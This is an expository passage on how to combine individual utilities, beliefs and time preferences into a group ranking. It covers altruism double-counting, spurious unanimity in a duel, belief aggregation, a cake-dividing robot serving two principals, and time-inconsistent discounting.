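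The results are better for problems where extra agents at a site still add something. In one such problem, the rule that was best when all agents could see each other stayed close to the best possible even when some or all of them could not see the others. The results cover only equilibria in which agents don't randomise, and some networks allow problems with no such equilibrium.

When the agents are people, the price of anarchy also depends on how we measure their utility. Suppose two players in a prisoner's dilemma each get 3 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 4 and the other player gets 1. In the only equilibrium, both defect and their utilities sum to 4. The highest possible sum is 6, so the price of anarchy is 2/3.

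If we triple the first player's numbers, the equilibrium stays the same, but its sum is now 6 + 2 = 8. The best possible sum is now 12 + 1 = 13, which they reach when the first player defects alone instead of when both cooperate. The price of anarchy therefore falls from 2/3 to 8/13. *Invariant Price of Anarchy and Multiplicative Smoothness* (Shilov, Nax and Bolognani, 2026) has an example with the same ratios, inverted as 3/2 and 13/8.

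Shilov and colleagues suggest multiplying the players' utilities instead of adding them. The product is 4 at the equilibrium and 9 when both cooperate. Tripling the first player's utilities changes these to 12 and 27, so the ratio stays at 4/9. Mongin's result that a ranking unaffected by such rescaling must be a dictatorship does not apply here, because this method measures everyone's utility from a baseline outcome, such as getting nothing, and the ranking can depend on that baseline. The designer has to choose the baseline.

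The drones don't have this problem. Their *G* is the value of the sites they cover, and the designer sets it without adding up the drones' utilities. Tripling one drone's reward changes neither its choices nor *G*.

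## Whether concern for others is counted once or twice

The designer of the drones can write down *G* without adding up anyone's utilities. A family or a government usually has to build its function from those of its members, and those functions may already include other members' good. If a family adds a child's utility to that of a mother who cares about him, it counts his good twice. The same double counting made the lake's value $50 instead of $30 in the survey of its two users.

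### The holiday and the summer camp

Let *s*₁ and *s*₂ be a parent's and child's self-regarding utilities, and *U*₁ and *U*₂ their full utilities. Suppose the parent gives the child's good half the weight of her own, and the child cares only about himself:

*U*₁ = *s*₁ + 0.5*s*₂

*U*₂ = *s*₂

The sum of their full utilities is *s*₁ + 1.5*s*₂. If the family can afford either a holiday worth 10 to the parent or a summer camp worth 8 to the child, the holiday wins by 10 to 8 when we add self-regarding utilities. When we add full utilities, the camp wins by 12 to 10, because the child's 8 counts fully in his own utility and at half weight in his parent's.

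The family can correct for this by giving the child's full utility a weight of 0.5, since *U*₁ + 0.5*U*₂ = *s*₁ + *s*₂. Both weights are positive, so the ranking still satisfies the Pareto condition.

But if the parent is more devoted, no positive weights on *U*₁ and *U*₂ will give *s*₁ + *s*₂. If *U*₁ = *s*₁ + 2*s*₂, her utility already gives the child's good twice the weight of her own, so we'd have to give *U*₂ a weight of −1 to get back to that sum. She values the camp at 16 and the holiday at 10, and her child also prefers the camp, but ranking the options by *s*₁ + *s*₂ would select her holiday.

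More generally, suppose the parent gives the child's self-regarding utility a weight of *α* and the child gives the parent's a weight of *β*. If *a*₁ and *a*₂ are the weights on their full utilities, the total is a multiple of *s*₁ + *s*₂ only when

*a*₁(1 − *α*) = *a*₂(1 − *β*).

Positive weights can always satisfy this equation if *α* and *β* are both below 1, but no positive weights can if one is above 1 and the other is below.

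### Whether to leave concern out

Like Milgrom, the philosopher Ronald Dworkin thought we should leave concern for others out of the total. Eden (2024), in *The Irrelevance of Intergenerational Altruism for Social Discounting*, describes their argument as strongest when the concern is moral. Someone who wants the child to go to camp because it would be good for the child is responding to a benefit we have already counted.

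Counting a parent's concern for her child can also be unfair. Suppose a charity has one free place at the camp, worth 8 to the child and 10 to an orphan nobody cares about. If the parent gives her child's welfare a weight of 0.5, everyone's full utilities sum to 12 if the child goes (8 for the child and 4 for the parent) and 10 if the orphan goes. The child therefore gets the place, though the orphan would benefit more, because the orphan has no parent whose concern adds to the total.

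On the other side, Eden cites the economist Debraj Ray, who doubts that a parent's concern is usually a moral opinion. Parents take pleasure in their children's happiness and suffer when their children do. If a child is ill and his mother is miserable about it, two people are suffering, so including both in the total doesn't count the same suffering twice.

Using Sen's distinction between sympathy and commitment, we could count a sympathetic parent's distress, which is part of her own welfare, and leave out commitment. But we can't always tell from people's choices which of the two motivated them.

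But if the utility functions represent preferences, it doesn't matter why people hold them. Eden points out that treating preferences about one's own consumption differently from preferences about other people's leads to violations of the Pareto condition, as it did for the devoted parent. Leaving some preferences out therefore means accepting that the system-level ranking will sometimes go against what everyone prefers.

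Harsanyi's theorem doesn't resolve this. Selinger (1986), in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem without Selfish Preferences*, proved the theorem without assuming that people are selfish, but argued that it has limited use in defending average utilitarianism or comparing people's utilities. The family's ranking by *s*₁ + 1.5*s*₂ illustrates one difficulty. It weights the parent's and child's full utilities equally but their self-regarding utilities unequally, so we can't say whether it treats them equally until we decide which of these is their welfare.

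### Deferring to each person about her own life

Mori argues for leaving other-regarding utility out of the total by starting from a principle about liberty. Under individual sovereignty, if two lotteries differ only in what happens to one person, the system must rank them as that person does. (The probabilities of everyone else's outcomes, including how those outcomes go together, must be the same in both lotteries.)

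This is a strong requirement. A car passenger and her government both want her to avoid injury, but the government may be more cautious than she is and make her wear a seatbelt. Although they rank all certain outcomes the same way, the law still violates her sovereignty because she would choose a different lottery.

Mori also assumes that each person's full utility is the sum of a self-regarding part and an other-regarding part, which excludes the mother who can't bear to eat while her child goes hungry. If the system has a von Neumann-Morgenstern (vNM) utility function, it then satisfies individual sovereignty exactly when that function is a weighted sum of the members' self-regarding utilities, with positive weights. The proof that sovereignty leads to this sum goes as follows:

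1. Take two lotteries that give Ann the same chances and everyone else the same chances, but correlate Ann's outcomes with other people's in different ways. Ann is indifferent, because her utility is a sum of two separate parts. The system must defer to her, so it is indifferent too. Its function is therefore also a sum of two parts, one for Ann's outcome and one for everyone else's.
2. The same is true for Bob and every other member. We can get from any outcome to any other by changing one person's outcome at a time, so the system's function is a sum with one term for each person.
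3. Now fix everyone else's outcome and vary only Ann's. The system must rank her lotteries as she does, so its term for Ann is her self-regarding utility with a new zero point and unit.

Sovereignty explicitly covers only choices that affect one person. But the theorem extends its effect to every choice, so a parent's love for her child can influence the system's ranking only through the weights.

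The second step can fail when resources are limited. If three houses must go to three people, one each, Ann can't change houses unless someone else does too. Sovereignty then doesn't restrict how the system ranks the allocations. We also can't tell from Ann's preferences whether she likes a house or just doesn't want Bob to have it. With a fourth house, people can move one at a time into the vacant one, and the theorem applies again.

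### When everyone wants to interfere

The parent in the example has non-paternalistic concern for her child, because she wants for him what he wants for himself. Paternalistic concern can go against the other person's own preferences. Mori cites a study by Jacobsson, Johannesson and Borgquist (2007), who found that people would rather give others a health treatment than cash. A paternalist's concern adds a second opinion about what the other person's good is, so it doesn't really count that good twice.

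If such opinions are strong enough, no system can satisfy both sovereignty and the Pareto condition. Suppose Ann and Bob each get 1 unit of utility from riding a motorcycle without a helmet, and each loses 2 units if the other does it.

| | Ann's full utility | Bob's full utility |
|---|---|---|
| Both wear helmets | 0 | 0 |
| Only Ann rides without one | 1 | −2 |
| Both ride without one | −1 | −1 |

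Only Ann's outcome differs between the first two rows, and she prefers the second, so by sovereignty the system must rank the second above the first. Only Bob's outcome differs between the second and third rows, and he prefers the third, so the system must rank the third above the second. The system must therefore rank the third row, where both ride without helmets, above the first, where both wear them. But Ann and Bob both prefer the first row to the third.

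Sen proved in 1970 that even a much weaker principle of liberty can conflict with the Pareto condition. Mori accepts the conflict and gives up the Pareto condition, noting that many economists find it less compelling when people care about each other's lives. This means that if Ann and Bob made a pact to wear helmets, the system would have to rank the result as worse, even though both would be glad of the pact.

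### Setting the weights

Mori's first theorem doesn't determine how much weight each person's self-regarding utility should get. Mori suggests basing the weights on the trade-offs people already make between each other, for example when they choose which charity to support. The system's weight on each person is the geometric mean of the weights that everyone gives that person. (The geometric mean of *n* numbers is the *n*th root of their product.)

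| | Weight on Ann | Weight on Bob | Weight on Carol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann's function | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bob's function | 1 | 1 | 1/8 |
| Carol's function | 1 | 1/8 | 1 |
| System's function | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

A geometric mean is used because trade-offs multiply. If a gain for Ann is worth two for Bob, and a gain for Bob is worth three for Carol, then a gain for Ann must be worth six for Carol. Ordinary averages don't preserve this consistency. Suppose one person thinks a gain for Ann is worth two for Bob, and another thinks it is worth half of one. On average, a gain for Ann is worth 1.25 for Bob, but a gain for Bob is also worth 1.25 for Ann, so each gain would be worth more than the other. The geometric mean is 1 in both directions.

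As with Harsanyi's weights, the 1/2 depends on our choice of units, so it doesn't mean that Bob counts half as much as Ann in the system's ranking. Doubling Bob's self-regarding utility numbers would halve everyone's weight on him, including the system's, and leave that ranking unchanged. Changing the unit of Bob's *full* utility doesn't matter either. If we multiply his row by 8, it becomes 8, 8 and 1, and the system's weights become 2, 1 and 1, the same proportions as before. With ordinary averages, the weights would go from about 1, 0.71 and 0.71 to 3.33, 3.04 and 1, so Carol's relative weight would fall only because we had changed Bob's units.

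Mori assumes that everyone puts some positive weight on everyone else and accepts each person's own preferences about her own life, including her attitude to risk, and admits that this is a strong assumption. Given at least three people with at least two possible outcomes each, the geometric mean is then the only rule that satisfies three conditions:

- If everyone has the same preferences, the system adopts them.
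- It doesn't matter who holds which preferences. Carol's concern for Bob therefore influences his weight as much as his concern for himself does.
- When a choice affects only some people, the system considers only everyone's preferences about those people's outcomes.

This rule takes account of people's concern for each other, but it can still reject a policy that they all favour. Suppose a policy lowers Ann's self-regarding utility by 11 units and raises Bob's and Carol's by 10 each. With the weights in the table, Ann favours the policy, because −11 + 10 + 10 = 9. Bob and Carol each narrowly favour it, because −11 + 10 + 10/8 = 0.25. But the system's total is −11 + 5 + 5 = −1, so the rule rejects the policy.

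People's prejudices also carry over into the rule's weights. If many people give little weight to members of some group, the system will too, and someone with a large family may count for more than someone without one. Mori raises this concern and suggests it as a reason to have courts and constitutions that don't simply follow people's preferences. The orphan's problem therefore returns, even though the rule leaves other-regarding utility out of the total.

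### When the onlookers decide

Eden and Piacquadio (2025), in *The Ethical Mirror*, keep the Pareto condition and reach nearly the opposite result. They show that a system that satisfies this condition must closely match people's ethical views. In their model, according to Mori, each person's utility is the sum of a self-regarding part, which depends on her own consumption, and an other-regarding part, which depends on everyone's consumption. The other-regarding parts almost entirely determine the system's ranking.

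The size of the group helps to explain this. Suppose a village has 1,001 people. Each villager's self-regarding utility is the number of coins she has, and her other-regarding utility is 0.1 times the sum of the square roots of everyone else's coins. This concern is weak, since one more coin for a villager who has 25 adds only about 0.01 to her utility. But the square root means she dislikes inequality among the other villagers.

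The village must choose between giving Ann 64 coins and Bob none, or giving them 25 each. Equal shares would lower Ann's full utility by 38.5 and raise Bob's by 24.7. Each of the other 999 villagers would gain only 0.2, because 0.1 × (√25 + √25) is 1 and 0.1 × √64 is 0.8. Together they would gain 199.8, so the sum of full utilities is 186 higher with equal shares. The sum of self-regarding utilities is higher with the unequal division, at 64 compared with 50.

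The village could reverse this result by giving Ann six times as much weight as everyone else. But it couldn't do the same for every villager, because multiplying everyone's weight by six would leave the ranking unchanged. However the village sets its weights, most people will have only a small share of the total, so other people's concern about a villager's income will usually outweigh that villager's own interest in it.

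Eden and Piacquadio conclude that people's aversion to inequality among strangers tightly limits how averse to inequality the system can be. They also find that if people are paternalistic about each other's choices, the system must be paternalistic too. In the village, if Bob gains 1 unit from riding without a helmet and each of 1,000 neighbours loses 0.002 units because they mind, a plain sum of full utilities favours stopping him, since the neighbours lose 2 units in total.

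Their result gives people who accept the Pareto condition a reason to take ordinary ethical opinions seriously. But someone who thinks the neighbours' views on Bob's helmet shouldn't count at all could use it as an argument against the Pareto condition. The mathematics shows only that we can't both keep the condition and ignore the neighbours' views, not which of the two to give up.

### When both totals give the same ranking

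Counting concern for others twice sometimes doesn't change how outcomes are ranked. If the parent and child each give the other's self-regarding utility a weight of 0.5, then *U*₁ + *U*₂ = 1.5(*s*₁ + *s*₂). Every total is multiplied by 1.5, so the ranking stays the same. This also holds in any group where everyone receives the same total amount of concern, including their concern for themselves.

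Eden argues that this is roughly true of successive generations. In the original example, the child had a parent who cared about him but the parent had nobody. Suppose we include a grandmother who also gives her child's self-regarding utility a weight of 0.5. The sum of their full utilities is now

*s*₀ + 1.5*s*₁ + 1.5*s*₂,

where *s*₀ is the grandmother's self-regarding utility. The parent and child now have equal weights, so the holiday beats the camp by 15 to 12. Only the grandmother has a smaller weight, and she would have the same weight as the others if we included her own mother.

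Eden proves that in an endless sequence of generations, adding up full utilities gives the same ranking as adding up self-regarding ones. The proof assumes that each person receives the same amount of concern from parents, children and more distant relatives, and that the total is finite. Under less convenient assumptions, the result requires constant population growth. Real growth rates vary, but usually slowly, and Eden estimates that including concern for descendants would have a negligible effect even under extreme assumptions.

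This depends on still counting the grandmother's preferences after she dies. If we drop them, the child's extra weight comes back. One reason to keep them is that the Pareto condition applies to preferences whether or not their owner is alive. If only experiences count, her grandchild's life after her death can't affect her, but she may have been happier while alive because she believed her family would do well. Eden shows that a planner who could make binding plans during her lifetime would take this happiness into account, and later carry out those plans as if she could still benefit from them.

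None of this resolves the orphan example. Eden assumes that everyone in a generation has the same consumption and the same number of children, so the result is about how to weigh one generation against another. Within a generation, some people receive much more love than others, so who should get the place at camp can still depend on which total is used.

Green (2019), in *J. S. Mill's Liberal Principle and Unanimity*, finds another kind of agreement in John Stuart Mill's principle that a group should be free to do what its members all want as long as they don't damage anyone else's interests. This seems to allow more than the Pareto condition would support, because an outsider might dislike what the group does even if it doesn't affect her interests. For example, Mill's principle lets Bob ride without a helmet even if Ann hates it.

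Green shows that, with some technical assumptions, the two principles approve exactly the same changes when people's concern for each other meets certain conditions. People must care only about their own and others' interests, and each must want her own interests to go better if nobody else's change. Their concern must be non-paternalistic, meaning that Ann, for example, doesn't object to a change everyone else likes if it doesn't harm her interests. And how they trade off some people's interests mustn't depend on how well off the rest are. This last condition excludes someone who wishes her neighbours well while they are poorer than she is but envies them once they are richer.

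Ann and Bob's dispute about helmets violates these conditions, but the devoted parent's concern for her child satisfies them. She and her child both want to move from the holiday to the camp, so both principles support the move. The parent with a weight of 0.5 wants the holiday, while her child wants the camp. Each would lose something by giving way, so neither principle supports a move in either direction.

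## When members differ in beliefs or in patience

The devoted parent and her child both wanted the summer camp, and they agreed about what it would be like. People can also back the same plan because they disagree about what will happen. Harsanyi's theorem excludes such cases by assuming that everyone uses the same probabilities. Without that assumption, the Pareto condition can require the system to adopt a plan that its own utility function rates as very bad.

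### The duel

Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, describe two gentlemen, here called Carl and Dan, who agree to fight a duel at dawn, though either can still back down. Each values winning at 1, dying at −5 and not fighting at 0, and each is 85% sure that he will win. Each therefore expects a utility of 0.85 × 1 + 0.15 × (−5) = 0.10 from the duel and prefers it to not fighting.

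But one of them will win and the other will die, so their utilities will add up to −4 whoever is right. A man with these utilities wants to fight only if he thinks his chance of winning is above 5/6. Their chances can't both be that high, so if they agreed on each man's chance of winning, at least one of them would back down.

Mongin called this kind of agreement spurious unanimity. Carl and Dan both prefer the duel only because they have opposite tastes about who should die and opposite beliefs about who will. Under the Pareto condition, the system must still rank the duel above no duel.

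### Why one function can't follow both sets of beliefs

Carl and Dan assign different probabilities to the duel's outcomes, so the duel isn't a lottery in the sense used above. We can describe it as an act, which gives an outcome for each possible state of the world, such as "Carl is the better shot". Leonard Savage showed in 1954 that if someone's preferences over acts satisfy certain axioms, we can infer both a utility function and a set of probabilities from those preferences.

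Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values*, study groups that combine their members' probabilities into one set of beliefs and their utilities into one set of values. They assume that the group's beliefs depend only on the members' beliefs and its values only on the members' values, that the group adopts any belief all its members share, and that its decisions are always Pareto optimal. They prove that the only rules for combining beliefs that meet these conditions are dictatorial, meaning that the group always adopts the beliefs of one particular member.

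Mongin reached a similar result in 1995 when he tried to extend Harsanyi's theorem to acts. Mongin and Pivato give a version for two people in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*. If both people and the system satisfy Savage's axioms, the Pareto condition holds, and the two people rank at least one pair of acts the same way, then the two people must have either the same utility function or the same probabilities.

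The duel shows where the trouble comes from. As in Harsanyi's theorem, the system must value each act at a weighted sum of the members' expected utilities. Suppose the weights are equal, and write *u*₁ for Carl's utility and *u*₂ for Dan's. Carl gives a probability of 0.85 to the state where he would win, and Dan gives it 0.15. The outcome in that state therefore contributes

0.85*u*₁ + 0.15*u*₂

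to the system's total. The outcome in the state where Dan would win contributes

0.15*u*₁ + 0.85*u*₂.

Under Savage's axioms, the system has to use the same utility function in both states and multiply it by the probability of each state. It can't, because Carl counts for nearly six times as much as Dan in one state and about a sixth as much in the other. Their relative weights would be the same in both states only if Carl and Dan gave each state the same probability. If they instead had the same utility function, we could average their probabilities without conflict.

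If the system can use a different utility function in each state, we can't tell what probabilities it assigns to the states. A contribution of 0.85*u*₁ + 0.15*u*₂ could come from a probability of 1/2 and a utility of 1.7*u*₁ + 0.3*u*₂, or from a probability of 1/4 and twice that utility. Mongin explored this option in detail and eventually argued against it.

Weakening Savage's other requirements doesn't help much either. Mongin and Pivato report that the impossibility remains if we keep only statewise dominance, the principle that an act is worse if its outcome is worse in every state. With equal weights, the duel scores −4 whoever wins and staying at home scores 0, so this principle rules out a duel that the Pareto condition requires. This conflict arises with any positive weights unless one man's weight is at least five times the other's.

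### Respecting agreement only where beliefs agree

Gilboa and colleagues keep Savage's axioms but apply the Pareto condition only to acts whose outcome probabilities all members agree on, such as a bet on a coin they all think is fair. If every member is indifferent between two such acts, the system must be indifferent too. Carl and Dan disagree about who will win, so the condition doesn't apply to the duel.

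This condition holds exactly when the system's utility function is a weighted sum of the members' utility functions and its probabilities are a weighted sum of theirs, with belief weights that add up to 1. (Keeping all the weights positive takes a stronger version of the condition.) The result for utilities is Harsanyi's theorem again. The result for beliefs is more surprising, because the condition applies only where beliefs already agree. Its proof starts with events that everyone thinks have a probability of 1/2:

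1. If everyone gives an event a probability of 1/2, they are all indifferent between getting a prize if it happens and getting the same prize if it doesn't.
2. The system must then be indifferent as well, so it also gives the event a probability of 1/2.
3. If events can be divided finely enough, the system's probability for any other event must then be a weighted sum of the members' probabilities, with the same weights every time.

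The weights on members' beliefs can differ from the weights on their utilities. When choosing a picnic spot, a family could rely mostly on the grandmother's weather forecasts without giving her wishes extra weight.

If the system gives Carl's and Dan's beliefs equal weight, it assigns each man an even chance of winning. Each man's expected utility is then −2, and the total is −4. Gilboa and colleagues conclude only that the two men's agreement can't justify the duel, not that the duel shouldn't take place.

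Their restriction still lets through some agreements that look spurious. Mongin and Pivato describe a case that we can picture as a prize behind one of three doors. Ann and Bob both start with probabilities of 0.49, 0.02 and 0.49 for the three doors. Ann then learns that the prize isn't behind the third door, and Bob learns that it isn't behind the first. Each now gives the middle door about a 4% chance. If they can open either the two outer doors or the middle one, both prefer the outer doors and put the chance of success at about 96%, so even the restricted condition favours the outer doors. But if we combine what they know, the prize must be behind the middle door.

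Averaging their probabilities makes this mistake too, since it gives the middle door 4%. Taking the geometric mean avoids it. Each outer door gets zero because one member has ruled it out, so all the probability goes to the middle door.

Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, gives a more general reason to combine beliefs this way. If a group is to maximise expected utility and update its probabilities on new evidence by Bayes' rule, then, given a minimal Pareto requirement and continuity, it must combine values by a weighted sum and beliefs by a geometric mean.

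Suppose Ann gives three doors probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 of hiding a prize, while Bob gives them 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8. They then both learn that the third door is empty. If we average their probabilities first and update afterwards, the first door's probability is 0.35/0.50 = 0.70. If they update first, Ann gives it 0.75 and Bob 0.5, which average 0.625. So the group's belief depends on whether we average before or after they learn about the third door. If we instead use the geometric mean, rescaled to sum to 1, the first door's probability is about 0.63 in either order.

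The drawback is that the system departs further from the Pareto condition. When Ann and Bob both want to open the outer doors and agree on the chances, a system that uses the geometric mean opens the middle one. Opening the middle door is clearly right when their beliefs come from separate pieces of reliable evidence, but it is harder to defend when they interpret the same evidence differently.

### When members aren't sure what to believe

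People who disagree may also be unsure of their own estimates. Suppose Ann thinks the chance of rain is somewhere between 20% and 40%, and she prefers one act to another only if it does at least as well at every probability in that range. Bob does the same with a range of 30% to 60%. A 2016 result by Danan and three co-authors implies that the system can give both of them positive weight under the Pareto condition as long as every belief it uses lies between 30% and 40%, where their ranges overlap. If Bob's range started at 50%, the ranges would not overlap and the system would have to give one of them no weight.

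That might suggest that small disagreements are harmless, but Nakamura (2025), in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, shows that they can matter a great deal. Nakamura lets people find some beliefs more plausible than others. Each person has a function *c*, which is zero for the beliefs she finds most plausible and larger for less plausible ones. She likes act *f* at least as much as act *g* if, for every belief *p*,

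(expected utility of *f* under *p*) + *c*(*p*) ≥ (expected utility of *g* under *p*).

A belief she finds implausible can therefore stop her from preferring *f* only if it favours *g* by more than *c*(*p*).

Nakamura assumes that each member has a preference between some two outcomes that all the other members are indifferent between. If the system has preferences of this kind too, the Pareto condition implies that its utility function is a weighted sum of the members', with no negative weights. Its *c* must also be at least as large as each member's *c* multiplied by that member's weight. The system must find some belief most plausible, and its *c* is zero there, so every member with a positive weight must also have a *c* of zero at that belief.

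The system can give everyone positive weight only if there is a belief that they all find most plausible. If Ann finds a 30% chance of rain most plausible and Bob finds 31% most plausible, the system must ignore one of them, even if each takes the other's estimate almost as seriously as their own. This holds even though Nakamura requires much less of the system than Savage did, and allows it to leave acts unranked or even to have intransitive preferences.

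Nakamura points out that research on markets found a similar condition. In that research, people with beliefs of this kind can reach a Pareto-optimal allocation without betting only if some belief is most plausible to all of them. Otherwise, they can find a bet that both sides want to take.

### An agent that settles bets

Betting also appears in agreements that don't look like bets. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) considers a robot, company or other agent that acts for two people, called its principals. Suppose Ann and Bob have bought a robot to divide a cake. Each values the whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. They don't care about the cake's colour, but Ann is 90% sure it will be red and Bob is 90% sure it will be green.

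If the robot always splits the cake, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Ann when it's red and to Bob when it's green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both prefer the second policy, although it makes the division depend on color, which neither of them cares about.

A robot that sees the cake and then maximises a fixed weighted sum of their utilities can't match this. Whatever the cake's colour, the robot splits it if Ann's share of the total weight is between 1/3 and 2/3, gives Bob nothing if her share is larger, and gives Ann nothing if it's smaller. At exactly 1/3 or 2/3 there is a tie, but however the robot breaks it, one of them expects a utility of at most 20.

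To get 27 each, the robot has to change the weights after it sees the cake. Critch and Russell derive how much they must change:

1. A Pareto-optimal policy maximises *w*₁ times Ann's expected utility plus *w*₂ times Bob's, for some weights *w*₁ and *w*₂. Each expectation uses that person's own beliefs.
2. Ann's expected utility is a sum over everything the robot might observe. Each term is the probability she gives to the observation, multiplied by the utility she expects after it. The same goes for Bob.
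3. Once the robot has made an observation *o*, it can affect only the terms for *o*. It should therefore maximise *w*₁*P*₁(*o*) times Ann's expected utility given *o*, plus *w*₂*P*₂(*o*) times Bob's, where *P*₁(*o*) and *P*₂(*o*) are the probabilities they gave to *o* in advance.

Each person's weight is multiplied by the probability that person gave to what happened. If Ann gave an observation 0.9 and Bob gave it 0.3, equal weights become 3 to 1 in Ann's favour. If the cake is red, the weights become 9 to 1, and the robot gives Ann all of it. If Ann and Bob had the same beliefs, the weights would never change and the result would be Harsanyi's sum.

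Gilboa and colleagues' system can give more weight to a good forecaster's beliefs without favouring her interests. The robot can't separate the two, because a better prediction gives Ann more of what she wants. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, an earlier version of the work, Critch (2017) notes that the weights behave like probabilities in Bayes' rule. The robot acts as if either Ann or Bob were right about both the world and what is worth pursuing, and the cake's colour were evidence of which. Critch calls this reading a bit unnatural, since the colour of a cake isn't evidence about whose wishes matter.

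### Whether the bet is fair or binding

The cake bet has the same structure as the duel. Whatever the cake's colour, the bet produces a total utility of 30, while splitting the cake would produce 40. If we average Ann's and Bob's beliefs, the bet gives each of them an expected utility of only 15, so Gilboa and colleagues' system would split the cake. Critch and Russell's rule, with equal weights, would also allow the duel, since each man expects to gain 0.10 from it.

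I don't expect one answer to suit every purpose. A contract has to attract people who haven't signed it yet, and they will judge it by their own beliefs. That is a good reason for a shared robot to settle bets, but not for an outside judge to think the group is better off with a total of 30 than with 40.

The bet also looks less fair if one side knows something the other doesn't. Critch and Russell assume that Ann and Bob know each other's beliefs and have already revised their own in response, so they both accept any remaining disagreement. Without this assumption, Ann might be taking advantage of Bob's ignorance. If she thinks Bob has better information, she might instead offer him a larger weight in return for sharing it. Critch leaves this kind of exchange for later work.

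Small differences in forecasting can also build up. If Ann assigns probability 0.9 and Bob 0.3 to each of ten separate observations, their initially equal weights become 3¹⁰ to 1, or about 59,000 to 1, in Ann's favor. Bob has then lost almost all his influence over the robot, though his needs haven't changed. Pareto optimality doesn't protect him at the start either, because a policy that ignores him completely is also Pareto optimal.

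Ann may also gain by lying about her beliefs, a problem Critch mentions but doesn't solve. Suppose she says red and green are equally likely and Bob is honest. If the cake is red, giving it all to Ann scores 0.5 × 30 = 15 and splitting it scores 0.5 × 20 + 0.1 × 20 = 12, so she gets all of it. If it's green, splitting it scores 0.5 × 20 + 0.9 × 20 = 28 and giving it all to Bob scores 0.9 × 30 = 27, so she gets half. By her real beliefs, she expects 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 20 = 29 instead of the 27 she would expect if she were honest. Bob expects 0.9 × 20 = 18, less than the 20 he would get if they always split the cake.

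Even an honest bet can break down once the result is known. After Bob sees that the cake is red, he would rather have half of it than none, and he no longer has a reason to favor the policy he chose. Critch and Russell acknowledge that such contracts work only if the principals remain willing to uphold them. In their model, the principals can't interfere with the robot after setting its policy, but real owners often can.

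### Averaging patience

People who agree about every probability can still disagree about how long to wait. A person's discount factor is the fraction of a good's value that remains for them when the good is delayed by one period. Suppose a patient person has a discount factor of 0.9, an impatient person has one of 0.5, and the pair weights their utilities equally.

| Delay | Patient | Impatient | Average |
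|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One period | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Two periods | 0.81 | 0.25 | 0.53 |
| Three periods | 0.73 | 0.13 | 0.43 |

If the pair must choose between 10 units of utility each now and 14 each next period, the 14 is worth 14 × 0.7 = 9.8, so they take the 10. If both options are one period further away, the 10 is worth 7 and the 14 is worth 14 × 0.53 = 7.42, so they plan to wait for the 14. But when the next period comes, they face the original choice and take the 10.

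The patient person always prefers the 14 and the impatient person always prefers the 10, so neither would change their mind alone. The pair is inconsistent because the impatient person cares so little about distant periods that the patient person mostly decides what happens then. As those periods get closer, the impatient person's preferences count for more.

The pair could avoid this by using a single discount factor of 0.7, which gives utility two periods away a weight of 0.49 instead of 0.53. But the pair would then reject some plans that both members like. Suppose a plan gives each member 47 units of utility now, takes away 140 next period and gives back 100 the period after. The patient member values it at 47 − 126 + 81 = 2, and the impatient one at 47 − 70 + 25 = 2. With a discount factor of 0.7, the plan is worth 47 − 98 + 49 = −2.

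Jackson and Yariv (2015), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, prove that this problem is general. If people who consume the same things over time differ at all in their patience, every Pareto efficient, non-dictatorial way of combining their utility functions is time-inconsistent. Non-dictatorial voting methods don't solve the problem, because they lead to intransitive decisions.

When the system adds up utilities, its inconsistency is a bias towards the present, like that of the pair that keeps taking the 10. In an experiment reported in *Present Bias and Collective Dynamic Choice in the Lab*, Jackson and Yariv (2014) asked people to act as social planners. Three quarters showed this bias and fewer than 2% were consistent over time. About a third chose as if they cared only about total utility, while the rest also seemed to care to varying degrees about how it was distributed. A government that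 keeps postponing a sacrifice may therefore be responding to citizens with different degrees of patience, even if none of them would postpone it alone.

### A reward that depends on the past

The same conflict can arise between one person's aims. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, gives the example of someone who must choose each day between work and play. A day of play is worth 0.5, with a discount factor of 0.5. A day of work is worth 0.3, with a discount factor of 0.9. Adding the two values gives the following totals:

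| Plan | Total value today |
|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 |
| Always work | 3.00 |
| Play today, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play for two days, then always work | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow. But tomorrow the person faces the same table and puts work off again. If she follows the best plan every day, she never works, which is the worst result.

Pitis proves that no merged reward can avoid this if it is Markovian, meaning that it depends only on the current situation and action. Pitis assumes that each objective and the merged preference satisfy the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms and are consistent over time. The merged preference must also be indifferent between two options whenever every objective is, give each objective some influence, and work for any set of objectives, including ones with different discount factors.

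To see why these conditions conflict, let *V*₁ and *V*₂ be the values of everything from tomorrow onwards, as the two objectives will measure them tomorrow. If the weights are *w*₁ and *w*₂ and the discount factors are *γ*₁ and *γ*₂, today's ranking of those futures depends on

*w*₁*γ*₁*V*₁ + *w*₂*γ*₂*V*₂.

Tomorrow, a merged reward that ignores the past will rank possible futures by *w*₁*V*₁ + *w*₂*V*₂. The two rankings always agree only if *γ*₁ = *γ*₂. Carl and Dan's differing beliefs caused the same problem, with probabilities in place of discount factors.

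The repair is also similar to Critch and Russell's. After each period, Pitis multiplies each objective's weight by its discount factor, so the agent needs to remember only one extra number for each objective. After a day of play, the weights are 0.5 for play and 0.9 for work. Working from then on is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.70, while playing for one more day first is worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 3 = 2.68, so she starts work as planned.

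She now has a single consistent ranking of her possible futures, but she can't compute it from a fixed sum of the two objectives. She has to keep them separate and track the weight of each. Pitis also leaves open what the merged discount factor should be. It could be the highest individual factor or whichever value keeps the weights adding up to 1, and choosing between such options requires a value judgement.

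Consistency also has a drawback, because the first day's preferences control every later day. After ten days, the weight on work is about 357 times the weight on play. That may suit someone trying to keep a resolution, but it is much less attractive when other people, such as future generations, make the later decisions. Pitis argues that we shouldn't have to carry out our ancestors' preferences, and suggests either resetting the weights periodically or letting the influence of past weights fade.

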